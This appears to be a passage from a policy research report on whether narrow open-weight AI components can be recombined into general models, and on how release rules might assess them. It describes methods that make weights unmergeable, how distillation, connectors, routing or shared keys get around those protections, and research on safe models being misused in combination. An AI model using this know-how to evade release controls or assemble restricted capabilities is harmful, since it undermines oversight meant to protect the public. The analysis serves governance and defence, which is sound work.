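Part of the reason is that the loss weights each term by the student's own probability, so a token the student rates as very unlikely gets almost no push, however high the teacher's probability for it. Suppose there are only two tokens and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.9. If the student gives that token 0.3, a training step pushes its score up about 70 times as hard as it would if the student gave it 0.001. Training from a specialist whose most likely tokens are missing from the student's shortlist resembles the 0.001 case much of the time.

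Kim and colleagues saw the effect in their five specialists. They trained the finance specialist with reinforcement learning, and plain on-policy distillation raised the student's finance score from 59.1 to 74.3, close to the specialist's 75.0. They made the medical and tool-use specialists by fine-tuning on new examples, and the student hardly improved in those two areas. Its tool-use score rose from 5.3 to 7.9, and its medical score fell slightly.

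Drift can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues got 52.6 on the same tool-use test with their own version of plain distillation. Some of the failure must have come from how the first team ran the training.

Averaging the weights first helps because it makes the student more likely to generate the tokens that the specialists rate as most probable. In the Kuaishou experiment, it raised the student's token overlap with the general reasoning specialist from 68.8% to 75.3%. The averaged model was slightly worse at general reasoning than the original student, yet it learned more from the same teachers. Kim and colleagues likewise found that a student with lower initial scores could finish ahead of one that started higher.

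Averaging the specialists' weights is rarely enough on its own when the specialists have drifted apart. Liang and colleagues moved the student's weights towards each specialist's in small steps. Business understanding improved almost at once, but general reasoning improved little, or got worse, until the student's weights were close to the specialist's. Averaging seven models moves the weights only a seventh of the way to each one.

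### When merging or offline distillation is enough

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, reached a quite different conclusion with specialists that had stayed closer to their base models. They trained the specialists from four base models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, using only reinforcement learning. They then combined three specialists at a time, covering either mathematics, instruction following and database queries, or three kinds of multi-step task.

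After careful tuning, two offline methods and two that used the student's own answers all recovered about 93% to 99% of the specialists' gains, and none was consistently best. For the largest model, full on-policy distillation took 383 GPU-hours on the first set of specialists. Fine-tuning on the specialists' successful answers took 26 GPU-hours, not counting the time to generate those answers.

Merging the weights recovered 99.0% of the gains for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 87.3% for the smallest model. Merging worked less well for the three multi-step specialists, whose skills overlapped more.

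Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons that had favored on-policy distillation. In each, the advantage shrank once they tuned the offline method separately and trained it only on correct answers. In the comparison closest to their own setup, the offline score rose from 23.8 to 32.1, against 32.6 for the on-policy method.

There is some doubt about the offline figures from Kuaishou because Liang and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, while Xie and colleagues found that offline methods worked best with rates about five times as high as on-policy ones. Liang and colleagues also ran task arithmetic and TIES with fixed settings, and Akiba's merges of three Mistral models showed how much a search for better settings can add. Drifted specialists are probably harder to combine, but a well-tuned simple method would likely do better than 10.7% or 42.3%.

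Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, report an intermediate case. They combined five specialists in different visual tasks, all derived from one Qwen vision-language model. The base model averaged 58.1 across the five domains. An equal-weight merge of the specialists scored 67.6 with no further training, and 50 updates of on-policy distillation raised that to 69.8. Using the best specialist in each domain would give 70.9, so the merge closed about three quarters of the gap between the base model and the specialists, and distillation closed most of the rest.

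However, two of the five specialists had already trained on many domains. One of them, a document-reading model, averaged 68.4 on its own, higher than the merged model. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about combining narrow models than it would be if all five specialists were narrow.

### What the successful cases had in common

In each of these successes, the student could already hold a conversation, follow instructions and attempt most of the tests before distillation, which improved its weak areas. Kuaishou's student started at 95% of the specialists' average score.

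The specialists also came from the student's base model or from the student itself, so they shared its architecture and tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens). Comparing the models' probabilities token by token requires a shared vocabulary.

Liang and colleagues also had the question sets they had used to train the specialists, and from these they selected questions that a specialist could answer but the student could not. Selecting questions at random from the same sets instead cut recovery by 13.9 percentage points. Someone who only downloads the specialists would have to find substitutes for these questions, as well as for the examples used to train a router.

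Computing power is less of an obstacle, because a few hundred GPU-hours is very little compared with pretraining. Whether a rule should also count the teachers' training is a separate legal question.

Distillation can also make a student narrower. Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student using multi-step specialists with eight billion parameters each. Fine-tuning the student on the specialists' answers recovered 99.3% of their gains, but lowered its scores on subjects outside the training by an average of 14.8 points. On-policy distillation recovered only 73.3% of the gains, but lowered those scores by 3.3 points.

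### Teachers from unrelated families

Distillation doesn't strictly need a common base model. Fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers works with any teacher, because the student's tokenizer can split the text into its own tokens. Copying the teacher's probabilities is harder when the tokenizers differ. If one model treats "running" as a single token and another splits it into "run" and "ning", their probabilities are for different tokens.

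*Beyond Token Alignment (2026)* traces earlier attempts back to FuseLLM, a 2024 method that roughly matched the two token sequences. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the points where both tokenizers split the text and compares the groups of tokens between those points.

*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) converts the teacher's probabilities into the student's vocabulary by assigning each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that it begins with. If the teacher gives "running" 0.5 and "runner" 0.2, and the longest match for both is "run", the student's target for "run" is 0.7.

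They tried this with three teachers and a Qwen student of two billion weights, on three tests of mathematics and three of programming.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before | Student after fine-tuning on answers | Student after converted probabilities | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.4 | 24.7 | 33.8 | 39.0 | 33.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 63.0 | 24.7 | 34.9 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
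| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.4 | 24.7 | 26.4 | 38.7 | 34.4 |

These gains are substantial, but they close less than half of the gap. Tokenizer differences may not be the main reason the rest remains. Qwen3-32B's tokenizer is the most similar to the student's, yet the student closed no more of the gap with Qwen3-32B as its teacher than with MiniMax-M2.7, whose tokenizer is the least similar. All the teachers were far larger than the student, which may limit how much it can learn from them.

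In one conversion run, the student learned to copy the way the teacher grouped spaces, which broke the indentation of its programs and cut their pass rate from 49% to 9%. Leaving the blank tokens out of the loss prevented this.

Wang and colleagues distilled each teacher into a separate copy of the student, so their results don't show that one student can combine skills from unrelated model families. There is a little evidence elsewhere. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) gained a further 1.30 points by using teachers with complementary strengths. *ACTD* (2026) trained a small pretrained Qwen model on several teachers, one of which had a different vocabulary, but all were versions of DeepSeek-R1 made for general reasoning. For now, combining unrelated specialists looks possible but much less effective than combining related ones.

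### Narrow teachers and no general student

None of these experiments tests the hardest case for a rule that allows narrow models to be published, in which every published model is narrow from the start and nobody has a general model to use as the student.

Many narrow models couldn't serve as teachers in the on-policy method, because a teacher has to give probabilities for the next token of a written answer. A vision encoder or a protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold cannot do this. A developer could instead fine-tune a language model on written questions and answers made from such a model's outputs. This might teach the language model to predict those outputs, but it would already need to understand the questions.

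Narrow language models could serve as teachers, but an untrained student would generate random tokens, and a teacher's probabilities for continuing those tokens would be nearly useless. The developer would first have to train the student offline on enough teacher-generated text for it to learn language, which would amount to pretraining a new model on synthetic data. The student would probably learn the teachers' tasks, but these studies give no reason to expect broad competence beyond those tasks.

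The specialists in these studies, however, are general models with extra training. Chang and colleagues' science and mathematics specialist lost much of its ability to find items on a computer screen, scoring 15.9 against the original model's 51.3. But it still beat the original at reading documents and answering general questions about images. Anyone who can download a specialist like that already has a general student to start from.

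## Does combination create generality, or does it come from the base model?

In nearly all the successful experiments so far, at least one of the parts was a general model or a fine-tuned version of one. A sceptic can turn this into an argument that reassembly hardly matters:

1. Successful combination nearly always starts from a general base model.
2. General base models are already public.
3. So the parts pass on the base model's generality and create none of their own.

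If this is right, restricting narrow parts would prevent very little, because anyone who wants a general model can simply download one.

### Does the base have to be general?

The first premise accurately describes past research. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* that nearly all successful merging methods use models from the same pretrained base. In practice, that base has usually been broad. An encoder and a language model can be joined without sharing a base, but in past work the language model was already general.

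However, merging needs a shared base, which isn't the same as a general one. *Merge++* (2026) lists a common pretrained starting point as the only requirement. Fine-tuned versions of one model merge because their weights stay close together and their units stay in the same order, neither of which depends on how much the base can do. Ten fine-tuned versions of a chess network might merge well, though the result would presumably still only play chess. Researchers mostly use general bases because they are useful and easy to get, so their successes can't show whether a narrow base would fail.

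### The general models that anyone can download

The second premise is true at the end of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares models on a single index and measures how long ago a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI in China, scored 337 and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be larger.

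Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that closed models manage tasks about 1.74 times as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months.

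Not every base model has been released, though. Google never published the PaLM-2 models used for some of the best merging results, and outsiders can't merge anything into the leading companies' strongest models.

It could also become less true. A rule that closed all new general models would leave the existing ones public. If closed models kept improving, the public ones would fall about another month behind every month, minus any gains people made by adding to them. Published parts would then matter more than they do now, because they would be one of the main ways to improve a public model.

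### What the parts add

Some results fit the third premise well. The gain from an adapter with just 13 parameters, for example, must come mostly from abilities the base model already had. When Hitit and colleagues merged randomly chosen public models, only the simplest method reliably raised general scores, usually by less than a point.

But added components can also supply abilities that the base model lacks. FlexOlmo's public model could barely write code or do mathematics, and the assembled model got most of its skill at both from the separately trained experts. Likewise, a text-only model can't interpret a photograph until someone attaches a vision encoder.

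The premise therefore needs rewording. The parts can supply new skills, while the base model supplies most of the abilities a single model needs to use them, such as understanding language and following instructions. The sceptic still has a good argument about generality, but a much weaker one about particular skills. A published virology expert module could be dangerous *because* the general base model it attaches to is already public.

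### If nobody had ever published a general model

The sceptic is describing the present world, in which general base models are open. If a strict version of "narrow open, general closed" had been in force from the beginning, people could download only models trained narrowly from the start. The right-hand column below is an inference from how each method works, since none of the experiments took place under those conditions.

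| Way of joining | What the general model contributes now | What would remain with only narrow models |
|---|---|---|
| Merging fine-tuned models | A common starting point for many different skills | Merges between versions of the same narrow model |
| Stacking adapters | Abilities that a small file can bring out | Small improvements to a narrow model |
| Attaching an encoder | Knowledge, reasoning and conversation | A working connection, but to a language model with a narrow range |
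| Assembling experts | The anchor and its attention layers | No broad anchor to train against |
| Distillation | A student that can already attempt most tasks | Separate skills, after something close to pretraining |

So the methods for combining models would carry over much better than the results. For example, a connector would still translate between two sets of vectors, but it would not enable a language model trained only to write captions to answer questions about chemistry.

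The expert groups from EMO can together restore a general model exactly, which makes them look like an exception, but their developer trained them jointly as one general model and would split them only afterwards. Each file could look narrow to an assessor even though it was trained as part of a general model. A rule meant to create this second world would have to cover how a developer trained a file as well as what the file can do.

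### Merging networks with different starting points

In the second world, most available networks would have unrelated starting points. *Model Merging* identifies differences in unit order as a main obstacle to merging such networks. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reorders one network's units to match the other's before averaging the two. Its fastest method compares only the weights and takes seconds.

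The loss barrier, the measure of success, is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two networks' weights. For wide image classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the barrier fell to zero. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it fell by 67%.

Ainsworth and colleagues also merged two networks trained on different data. The first trained on 20% of the images from the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and 80% from the other 50, and the second trained on the remaining images. The merged network had a lower loss over all 100 classes than either original network, but it was no more accurate.

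Reordering alone isn't enough for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also rotated the vectors that pass between layers and used training data to find the best alignment. This lowered the barrier from 1.69 with plain averaging to 0.00 for small image transformers on CIFAR-10, and from 4.35 to 0.41 for two small GPT-2-style language models. In the usual units, a 0.41 rise in loss means the blended model gives the correct next token about two thirds of the probability that the originals do, while a rise of 4.35 cuts it to about 1/77.

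These are advances in aligning networks, but both networks in each pair had learned the same task. They show that two versions of one skill can share a set of weights, while a general model would need many different skills to share them.

Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023) come closest to the second world in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training*. They trained five image classifiers from scratch, each on a different set of 200 ImageNet classes, and merged them in pairs. ZipIt runs images through both networks, finds units that respond alike and averages them. It can also pair units within the same network, which frees space for units that have no counterpart in the other. A partial version merges only the early layers and keeps the later ones as separate branches.

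For the first column of scores below, someone tells the model which group of 200 classes includes the correct one for each picture. For the second, the model has to choose among all 400.

| Method | Given the right 200 classes (%) | All 400 classes (%) | Computation (one network = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 37.4 | 37.2 | 1.0 |
| Plain averaging | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Git Re-Basin | 5.5 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
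| ZipIt, all 50 layers merged | 13.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| ZipIt, first 22 layers merged | 65.0 | 55.8 | 1.6 |
| ZipIt, first 10 layers merged | 69.9 | 60.9 | 1.8 |
| Both networks kept whole | 72.4 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The fully merged network did far worse than either parent model, even though each parent had been trained on only half of the classes. The good scores came from keeping most of the layers separate, which is closer to storing two models in one file than to merging them.

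ZipIt did much better on CIFAR-10, where a full merge of two networks that had each learned five classes scored 79.1%, against 87.4% for using both unmerged. But Stoica and colleagues had trained those networks to match CLIP's text vectors for the class names, so the two already shared an output format that came from a broad model, which would not be available if only narrow models were released.

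A little training may help when merging models with different starting points. *SyMerge* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports successful merges of such models after adapting a single layer for each task.

### Merging across sizes and families of language model

More recent work has tried to merge language models with different architectures. The models were already general in each case, so the results can help show whether merging requires a shared base model, but they can't show whether a general result requires a general base model.

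Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, padded a smaller Qwen model, mostly with zeros, to match the shape of a larger one, and then averaged the two. Over 16 tests, the model with 14 billion weights averaged 70.4, the one with 32 billion averaged 74.2, and the best blend averaged 75.3. That blend was at least 96% one model, because they tried only blends with 2%, 4%, 96% or 98% of the larger model, as anything between about 10% and 90% collapsed.

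In another experiment they cut the 32-billion-weight model down to the size of a three-billion-weight model and mixed a small amount of the result into the smaller model. The smaller model's score on school mathematics rose from 65.7 to 70.3. Random noise of a similar size raised it to 68.1, so about half of the gain didn't depend on the larger model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, noise explained only about a sixth of the gain, so something did transfer from the larger model there.

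Chen and colleagues' method, HeteroFusion, moves skills between adapters for unrelated models. They trained a small network to read adapters for a Qwen model and predict corrections to an adapter for a Llama model, using 300 examples of each task. On six tests of finding names in text, sorting them by type and identifying the relations between them, the corrected Llama model averaged 71.4 on F1, a score that penalizes both missed and false answers. Training Llama directly on the same examples gave 67.6, and separate Llama specialists with full training data averaged 78.4. Moving a skill therefore no longer strictly requires a shared base. But both models could already read and follow instructions, and all six tasks were similar.

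### Stitching one network onto another

Stitching avoids averaging altogether. It runs an input through the early layers of one network, translates the result with a small trained layer and passes it to the later layers of another. If R is the front of the first network, T the back of the second and S the stitch layer, the combined model computes

F(x) = T(S(R(x))),

and only S trains.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched together large vision encoders from different developers. DINOv2 had been trained on images alone, and SigLIP 2 on images with text. Training the stitch layer only on the final task worked badly when the join came early. With a join after layer 2 of 24, accuracy on a set of satellite photographs was 25.1%. It rose to 51.7% when they first trained the layer to reproduce the second network's final output.

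Joining the encoders at later layers worked better. After layer 22, the two combinations scored 71.8% and 72.2%. An extra trained layer might improve any network, so the team also inserted the same layer into each encoder alone, which gave 69.9% and 68.9%. The remaining gain of two or three points suggests that the encoders had complementary strengths. A stitch layer trained on 1.1 million general images did nearly as well on the satellite photographs as one trained on that task, so one person could publish the layer for others to reuse.

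When CLIP, the weakest encoder in the comparison, provided the early layers, the stitched model beat CLIP but not the stronger network that provided the later layers. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak encoder discards details that later layers can't recover. If so, narrow models may combine poorly, because training on one task does little to preserve details that only other tasks need. The encoders in this study were all broad models, so the experiment doesn't test this directly.

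### Covering many tasks and combining skills

A collection of narrow models can cover many tasks without being able to combine their skills. A program that picks the right model for each job can handle translation, arithmetic and chart reading separately, but a question about a chart in a Japanese report may need all three skills at once. Ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so most of what a general model can do involves combining skills. Errors also accumulate when a problem needs several skills in a row. A model that gets each of four skills right 90% of the time will solve the whole problem about 66% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and it can chain the skills at all.

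ZipIt reports results for two ImageNet networks kept whole and used together. The network trained on an image's class identified it correctly 72.4% of the time, but the pair was correct only 63.3% of the time when choosing among all 400 classes. Neither network had learned to tell its own classes from the other's, so in about one in eight of the cases where the right network had the correct answer, the other gave a wrong class higher confidence.

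Merged language models have sometimes combined skills successfully. The merge that solved mathematics problems in Japanese did much better than any of its parents, and merges of eight PaLM-2 specialists did well on kinds of tasks that none of the specialists had trained on. In both cases, the general base model probably already had some ability to connect the skills.

The test with invented facts about married couples separates the two abilities more clearly, because the facts existed only in the adapters. Even with a large general base model, the combined models usually failed on questions that needed one fact from each adapter until both adapters had trained on worked examples of chaining two facts. At least in that experiment, the parts had to learn to combine their skills.

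A threshold based on breadth therefore needs test questions that require several skills at once. If it only counts separate tasks, ten narrow models behind a program that picks between them will score as high as a general model that can do the same ten tasks.

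## Can weights be released in a form that resists merging?

People can merge fine-tuned versions of one base model because fine-tuning leaves their weights close together. To prevent this, a developer can move a model's weights far from those of the other versions before publishing it. Done well, this barely changes the model's outputs, but anyone who merges it with another version gets a model that is bad at the tasks both were fine-tuned for. Researchers call such a model unmergeable. A regulator could in principle allow developers to release narrow models openly only if they are unmergeable.

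Most of the research has a different purpose, protecting intellectual property. In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) report nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face and worry about a "free-rider" who ignores a company's license and merges its specialist model into another at almost no cost. Watermarks can reveal this only afterwards. The free-rider in these papers has little data or computing power and wants to save money, which may not describe someone trying to get around a safety rule.

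### Moving the weights without changing the output

An attention layer computes a query and a key for each token. If the rows of Q are the queries and the rows of K are the keys, the product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which determines how much one token draws on the other. The layer uses Q and K only through this product. For any invertible matrix M,

(QM)(KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QMM⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ,

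where M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M. The layer gets Q and K by multiplying its input by weight matrices, so a developer can build M into those weights before publishing them.

Take two tokens, and write each matrix with a semicolon between its rows:

Q = [4 0; 0 4], K = [1 0; 0 1], M = [0 2; 2 0].

Here QKᵀ = [4 0; 0 4], so each token scores 4 with itself and 0 with the other. The protected model has QM = [0 8; 8 0] and KM⁻ᵀ = [0 0.5; 0.5 0], and their product is again [4 0; 0 4].

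If someone averages the protected model with an unprotected copy of the same model, the average query matrix is [2 4; 4 2] and the average key matrix is [0.5 0.25; 0.25 0.5], which gives the scores [2 2.5; 2.5 2]. Each token now draws slightly more on the other token than on itself, so the merge fails even though the two original models behave identically.

The same trick works on a second pair of matrices in the layer, which determine what one token passes to another. Wei and colleagues' method, PaRaMS, uses a simple form of it, multiplying by random scaling factors. PaRaMS also reorders the units in the feed-forward layers to move the weights as far as possible from the base model's.

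*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MergeLock. It changes only the attention layers but uses a more complicated M for each part of them, combining random mixing, reordering and scaling. In one image model, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the query and key weights an average distance of 0.3 from the base model's. PaRaMS increased this distance to 20.1 and MergeLock to 270.3.

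*Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents MergeBarrier, which chooses M to push a merged model as far as possible from the original. MergeBarrier also replaces the feed-forward weights with the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the same calculation. This adds computation, but Li and colleagues expect little delay because much of it can run in parallel.

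### Training a model to fail when merged

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, change what the weights contain instead of finding an equivalent set. Their method, MergeGuard, has two stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with a penalty on large weights, so that what it has learned about the task spreads across many small weights.
2. Find the layers that matter most for accuracy and leave them alone. In the other layers, select the most important weights and subtract some of their fine-tuning changes.

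The second stage computes

θ̂ = θ′ − β m ⊙ τ′,

where θ′ is the model after the first stage, τ′ is its task vector, and m is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the rest. Chen and colleagues set β to 1 in all their experiments, which returns the selected weights exactly to their base-model values. They argue that the model can tolerate this alone because its knowledge is spread out, while merging adds enough further interference to ruin it.

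Their tests of the separate stages only partly support that explanation. On car models, either stage alone left a merged model with more than 72% accuracy, but the two together cut it to 38.2%. On traffic signs, the first stage alone cut merged accuracy to 12.2%, and adding the second did not lower it further. Perhaps much of the penalty's effect comes from pulling the weights towards zero, and so away from the base model.

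In TRAP², the scaling-sensitive method that Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, propose, training makes an adapter work at full strength and fail at any other strength. Let L(s) be the loss when the adapter's change to the base model has s times its normal size. Training minimizes

J = L(1) − λ · average of w(s)L(s),

where the average covers random values of s that aren't close to 1, and w(s) = 1/s gives more weight to small values. The first term keeps the adapter accurate in normal use, and the second rewards it for failing at other strengths. Averaging eight adapters applies each at s = 1/8, where a protected adapter does badly.

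TRAP² also works on whole fine-tuned models, but the gap it fills is in protecting adapters. An adapter's developer can't alter the base weights that users already have, so a matrix M built into the adapter doesn't cancel properly. When Jang and colleagues adapted MergeLock to adapters for a small CLIP model, average accuracy in normal use fell from 88.1% to about 6%. PaRaMS kept most of the original accuracy but did almost nothing to prevent merging. Wei and colleagues had reported some protection for Llama 2 adapters, so the level of protection may depend on how people merge them. MergeGuard doesn't cover adapters.

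### How well the protection works

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after protection. All the merges use task arithmetic, but the tasks and the number of merged models vary, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Model and test | Used alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | Llama 2, emotions in text | 99.8 → 99.8 | 97.6 → 21.4 |
| MergeLock | Large CLIP model, pairs from eight image tasks | unchanged by design | 91.6 → 4.4 |
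| MergeBarrier | Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, school mathematics | 58.8 → 57.9 | 62.2 → 0.0 |
| MergeGuard | Large CLIP model, eight image tasks | 94.1 → 92.4 | 84.5 → 40.3 |
| TRAP² | Adapters for a large CLIP model, eight image tasks | 92.4 → 93.7 | 62.9 → 33.6 |

Researchers have also tested these methods on other kinds of model. MergeLock cut the accuracy of merged Flan-T5 language models from between 79% and 88% to almost zero. MergeGuard cut a merged Mistral-7B model's score on school mathematics from 75.7% to zero. PaRaMS turned the output of merged image generators into near-noise, and TRAP² gave similar results on mathematics adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. None of the language models had more than 13 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the methods work on much larger ones.

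Chen and colleagues' summary says that MergeGuard lowers the accuracy of merged models by up to 90%, while the protected model loses less than 1.5% when it runs alone. Their detailed results show larger losses for the protected model running alone, with accuracy falling by 4.1 points on identifying car models, 4.4 on the EuroSAT satellite images and 2.0 on textures. For two other tasks, the paper gives two different scores for what appears to be the same protected model, and the lower scores would put those losses above 1.5 points too.

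The damage to merged models also varied with the merging method. On a set of everyday scenes, MergeGuard cut accuracy from 73.9% to 54.3% with task arithmetic, but only from 76.5% to 70.8% with TIES. A release test that tries only one merging method could therefore be badly misleading.

Two teams also got very different results for the same protection, PaRaMS. Wei and colleagues found that merges involving a PaRaMS-protected model scored about 6% to 7% on average, including with the large CLIP model. Chen and colleagues tested PaRaMS on that architecture and got merged scores averaging 63.4%. They don't explain the difference, but the two teams may have merged different combinations of models.

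In the TRAP² experiments, merges of unprotected adapters already performed poorly. The large CLIP model averaged 60.6% without any added training, and merging eight ordinary adapters by task arithmetic raised that by only 2.3 points. Better merging methods raised it by up to 14 points. Protection brought every merge below the base model, which is a clear success, but the merges had less ability to lose than the adapters' individual scores suggest.

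### Joining methods that remain open

If a protected model still answers normally by itself, its outputs can be used to train another model, a process called distillation. Wei and colleagues expect distillation to get around every protection that keeps a model useful. In their test, a merge that used a distilled replacement for the protected model scored 82.3%, compared with 84.1% without protection.

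They consider this impractical because it requires suitable data and costs more than fine-tuning a new model. That argument is reasonable for free-riders but weaker for people trying to assemble a model that a rule keeps closed. Many organizations could afford the few hundred GPU-hours that the earlier distillation experiments took.

Adding a connector should also still work, because the symmetry methods preserve the attention layer's output for any input, including image vectors. Developers who keep the language model frozen would notice no difference apart from MergeBarrier's small approximation error. Those who train it further might need to adjust their training settings, because the weights differ even though the function is the same. None of these papers tests connectors, and MergeGuard and TRAP² preserve accuracy only on the tasks their developers trained for.

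Methods that keep the parts separate, such as routing between whole models, avoid the problem in the same way. For example, reordering the units inside one of FlexOlmo's experts would not change the expert's output. TRAP² is ineffective against a router that selects one adapter at a time and applies it at full strength, because a protected adapter works well in that setting.

These protections have a poor record against determined opponents, even at preventing merging. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) reports weaknesses shared by PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier.

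### Whom a release condition would bind

The condition would work best for a developer who doesn't want others to merge the model. MergeLock changes the weights using a set of matrices that serves as a secret key, and anyone with the key can restore the original version. Wang and colleagues present this as a benefit, since a company can let its partners merge a model that others can't. But a developer who splits a general model on purpose could also pass a merging test and share the key later. Several coordinating developers could do the same. A regulator could require them to destroy the key, but would struggle to check that they had.

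In the remaining case, accidental assembly, the protection would at least stop casual merging, because unrelated developers have no reason to share a key. But merging has achieved least in this case, as the small gains from randomly chosen public models showed. The condition would also apply only to new releases, so people could still merge the unprotected models that are already public.

Honest users would lose a little accuracy, and they could no longer make useful combinations such as Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model. Li and colleagues cite research that uses merging to remove hidden backdoors from models and to restore safety training that fine-tuning has weakened, so a blanket condition would also obstruct some safety work. With TRAP², users couldn't turn down an adapter's strength to get a milder effect. In tests on image tasks, applying a protected adapter at half strength severely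 reduced accuracy.

A TRAP² adapter often makes a merged model worse at the other adapter's task too, and someone who doesn't know about the protection may waste time looking for a mistake in the merge. Jang and colleagues recommend including a short notice with each release that the adapter is meant for use alone and may not behave reliably when merged.

Developers would also have extra work before each release. TRAP² makes each training step take 1.72 times as long, although training reached the same accuracy sooner on five of eight tasks. Developers using it have to tune λ separately for each dataset. PaRaMS and MergeLock need no retraining, so they would be easier for a small developer to use.

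The papers that introduce these five methods describe research experiments. None mentions a regulator that requires unmergeable releases or an AI developer that has adopted any of the methods.

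## How should a component be assessed when others are already public?

Developers can't reliably stop people from joining published weights, so an assessor has to estimate what a new component would let people do with the ones already public. Let S be the set of public components, and let v(S) be the best score anyone could reach on a particular test using any of them, joined in any way. The marginal contribution of a new component i is then

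v(S with i) − v(S).

It can't be negative, because anyone who finds the new component useless can leave it out. An assessor learns little about v from a failed attempt to combine components, because another way of joining them may work far better, as it did for Sakana AI's three Mistral models.

### A worked example

Suppose a release rule sets a limit of 60 points on some test. One developer wants to publish a vision encoder, and another wants to publish a language model.

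| Public components | Best score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Encoder only | 5 |
| Language model only | 40 |
| Both | 70 |

Each component passes on its own, but together they exceed the limit by 10 points. The encoder adds 5 points if released first and 30 (70 − 40) if released second. The language model adds 40 if released first and 65 (70 − 5) if released second. The separate scores add up to 45. The other 25 of the 70 points appear only when someone has both components, and the formula counts all 25 toward the later release.

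An assessor who compares the total with the limit would therefore block whichever developer applied second. If the language model were already public, the assessor would refuse the encoder, even though it scores only 5 by itself. If the encoder were public first, the assessor would refuse the language model instead. Either refusal would keep the public total below 60, but developers would have a reason to publish early, before someone else's release brought the total too close to the limit.

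Limiting what each release adds, instead of the total, makes the order matter even more. With a limit of 50 points per release, the language model could come out first (adding 40) and the encoder second (adding 30), and the public would have the full 70. If the encoder came out first, the language model would add 65 and exceed the limit.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit by averaging a component's contribution over every order in which the components could have appeared, so the result doesn't depend on which came first. Here the encoder's share is (5 + 30)/2 = 17.5 and the language model's is (40 + 65)/2 = 52.5, which add up to 70. A court might use these shares as a starting point for dividing liability after someone has used both components to cause harm. But the shares don't account for intent, and a developer who designed a component to complete a dangerous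 combination deserves more blame than one who couldn't have foreseen it.

Shapley shares also make a poor release test, because both are below 60 and they change when other people publish components. Suppose a third developer releases a second encoder that works just as well as the first. Each encoder's share is now about 6.7 and the language model's is 56.7, although the original files are unchanged. Once the language model and one encoder are public, the other encoder's marginal contribution is zero, so refusing to release it would achieve nothing. A new general-purpose image encoder is in roughly this position today, unless it is clearly better than the public ones.

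Testing components separately can miss harmful behavior as well as ability. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe alone. *LoRango* (2026) reports that adapters that seem harmless individually can behave harmfully as a pair.

### Choosing what to test

Finding v exactly would mean testing every possible set of components. With n components there are 2ⁿ sets, so 20 components give 1,048,576. At one GPU-hour per set, that would keep a single GPU busy for about 120 years, and a 21st component would double the work. Each set also allows several ways of joining the parts, with many possible settings. A tester can only find combinations that work well and treat the best score as a lower bound on v. Three things make that bound more useful:

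1. Choose likely partners. For a language model, these are the best public encoders. For an adapter, they are its own base model and the popular adapters for that base. For an expert module, they are its anchor and the other experts trained against that anchor. With 20 public components, testing a new one with each of them takes 20 tests, and testing it with every two of them takes another 190. For merges, comparing the models' hidden states could shorten the list further.
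2. Fine-tune for the worst case. A combination may do badly until someone trains it a little. LLaVA, for example, was a poor assistant until its second stage of training, so a tester who stopped after the first would have badly underestimated what its encoder and language model could do together.
3. Retest when new parts appear. Jones and colleagues recommend testing throughout the time a model is in use, because any later release could create new risks.

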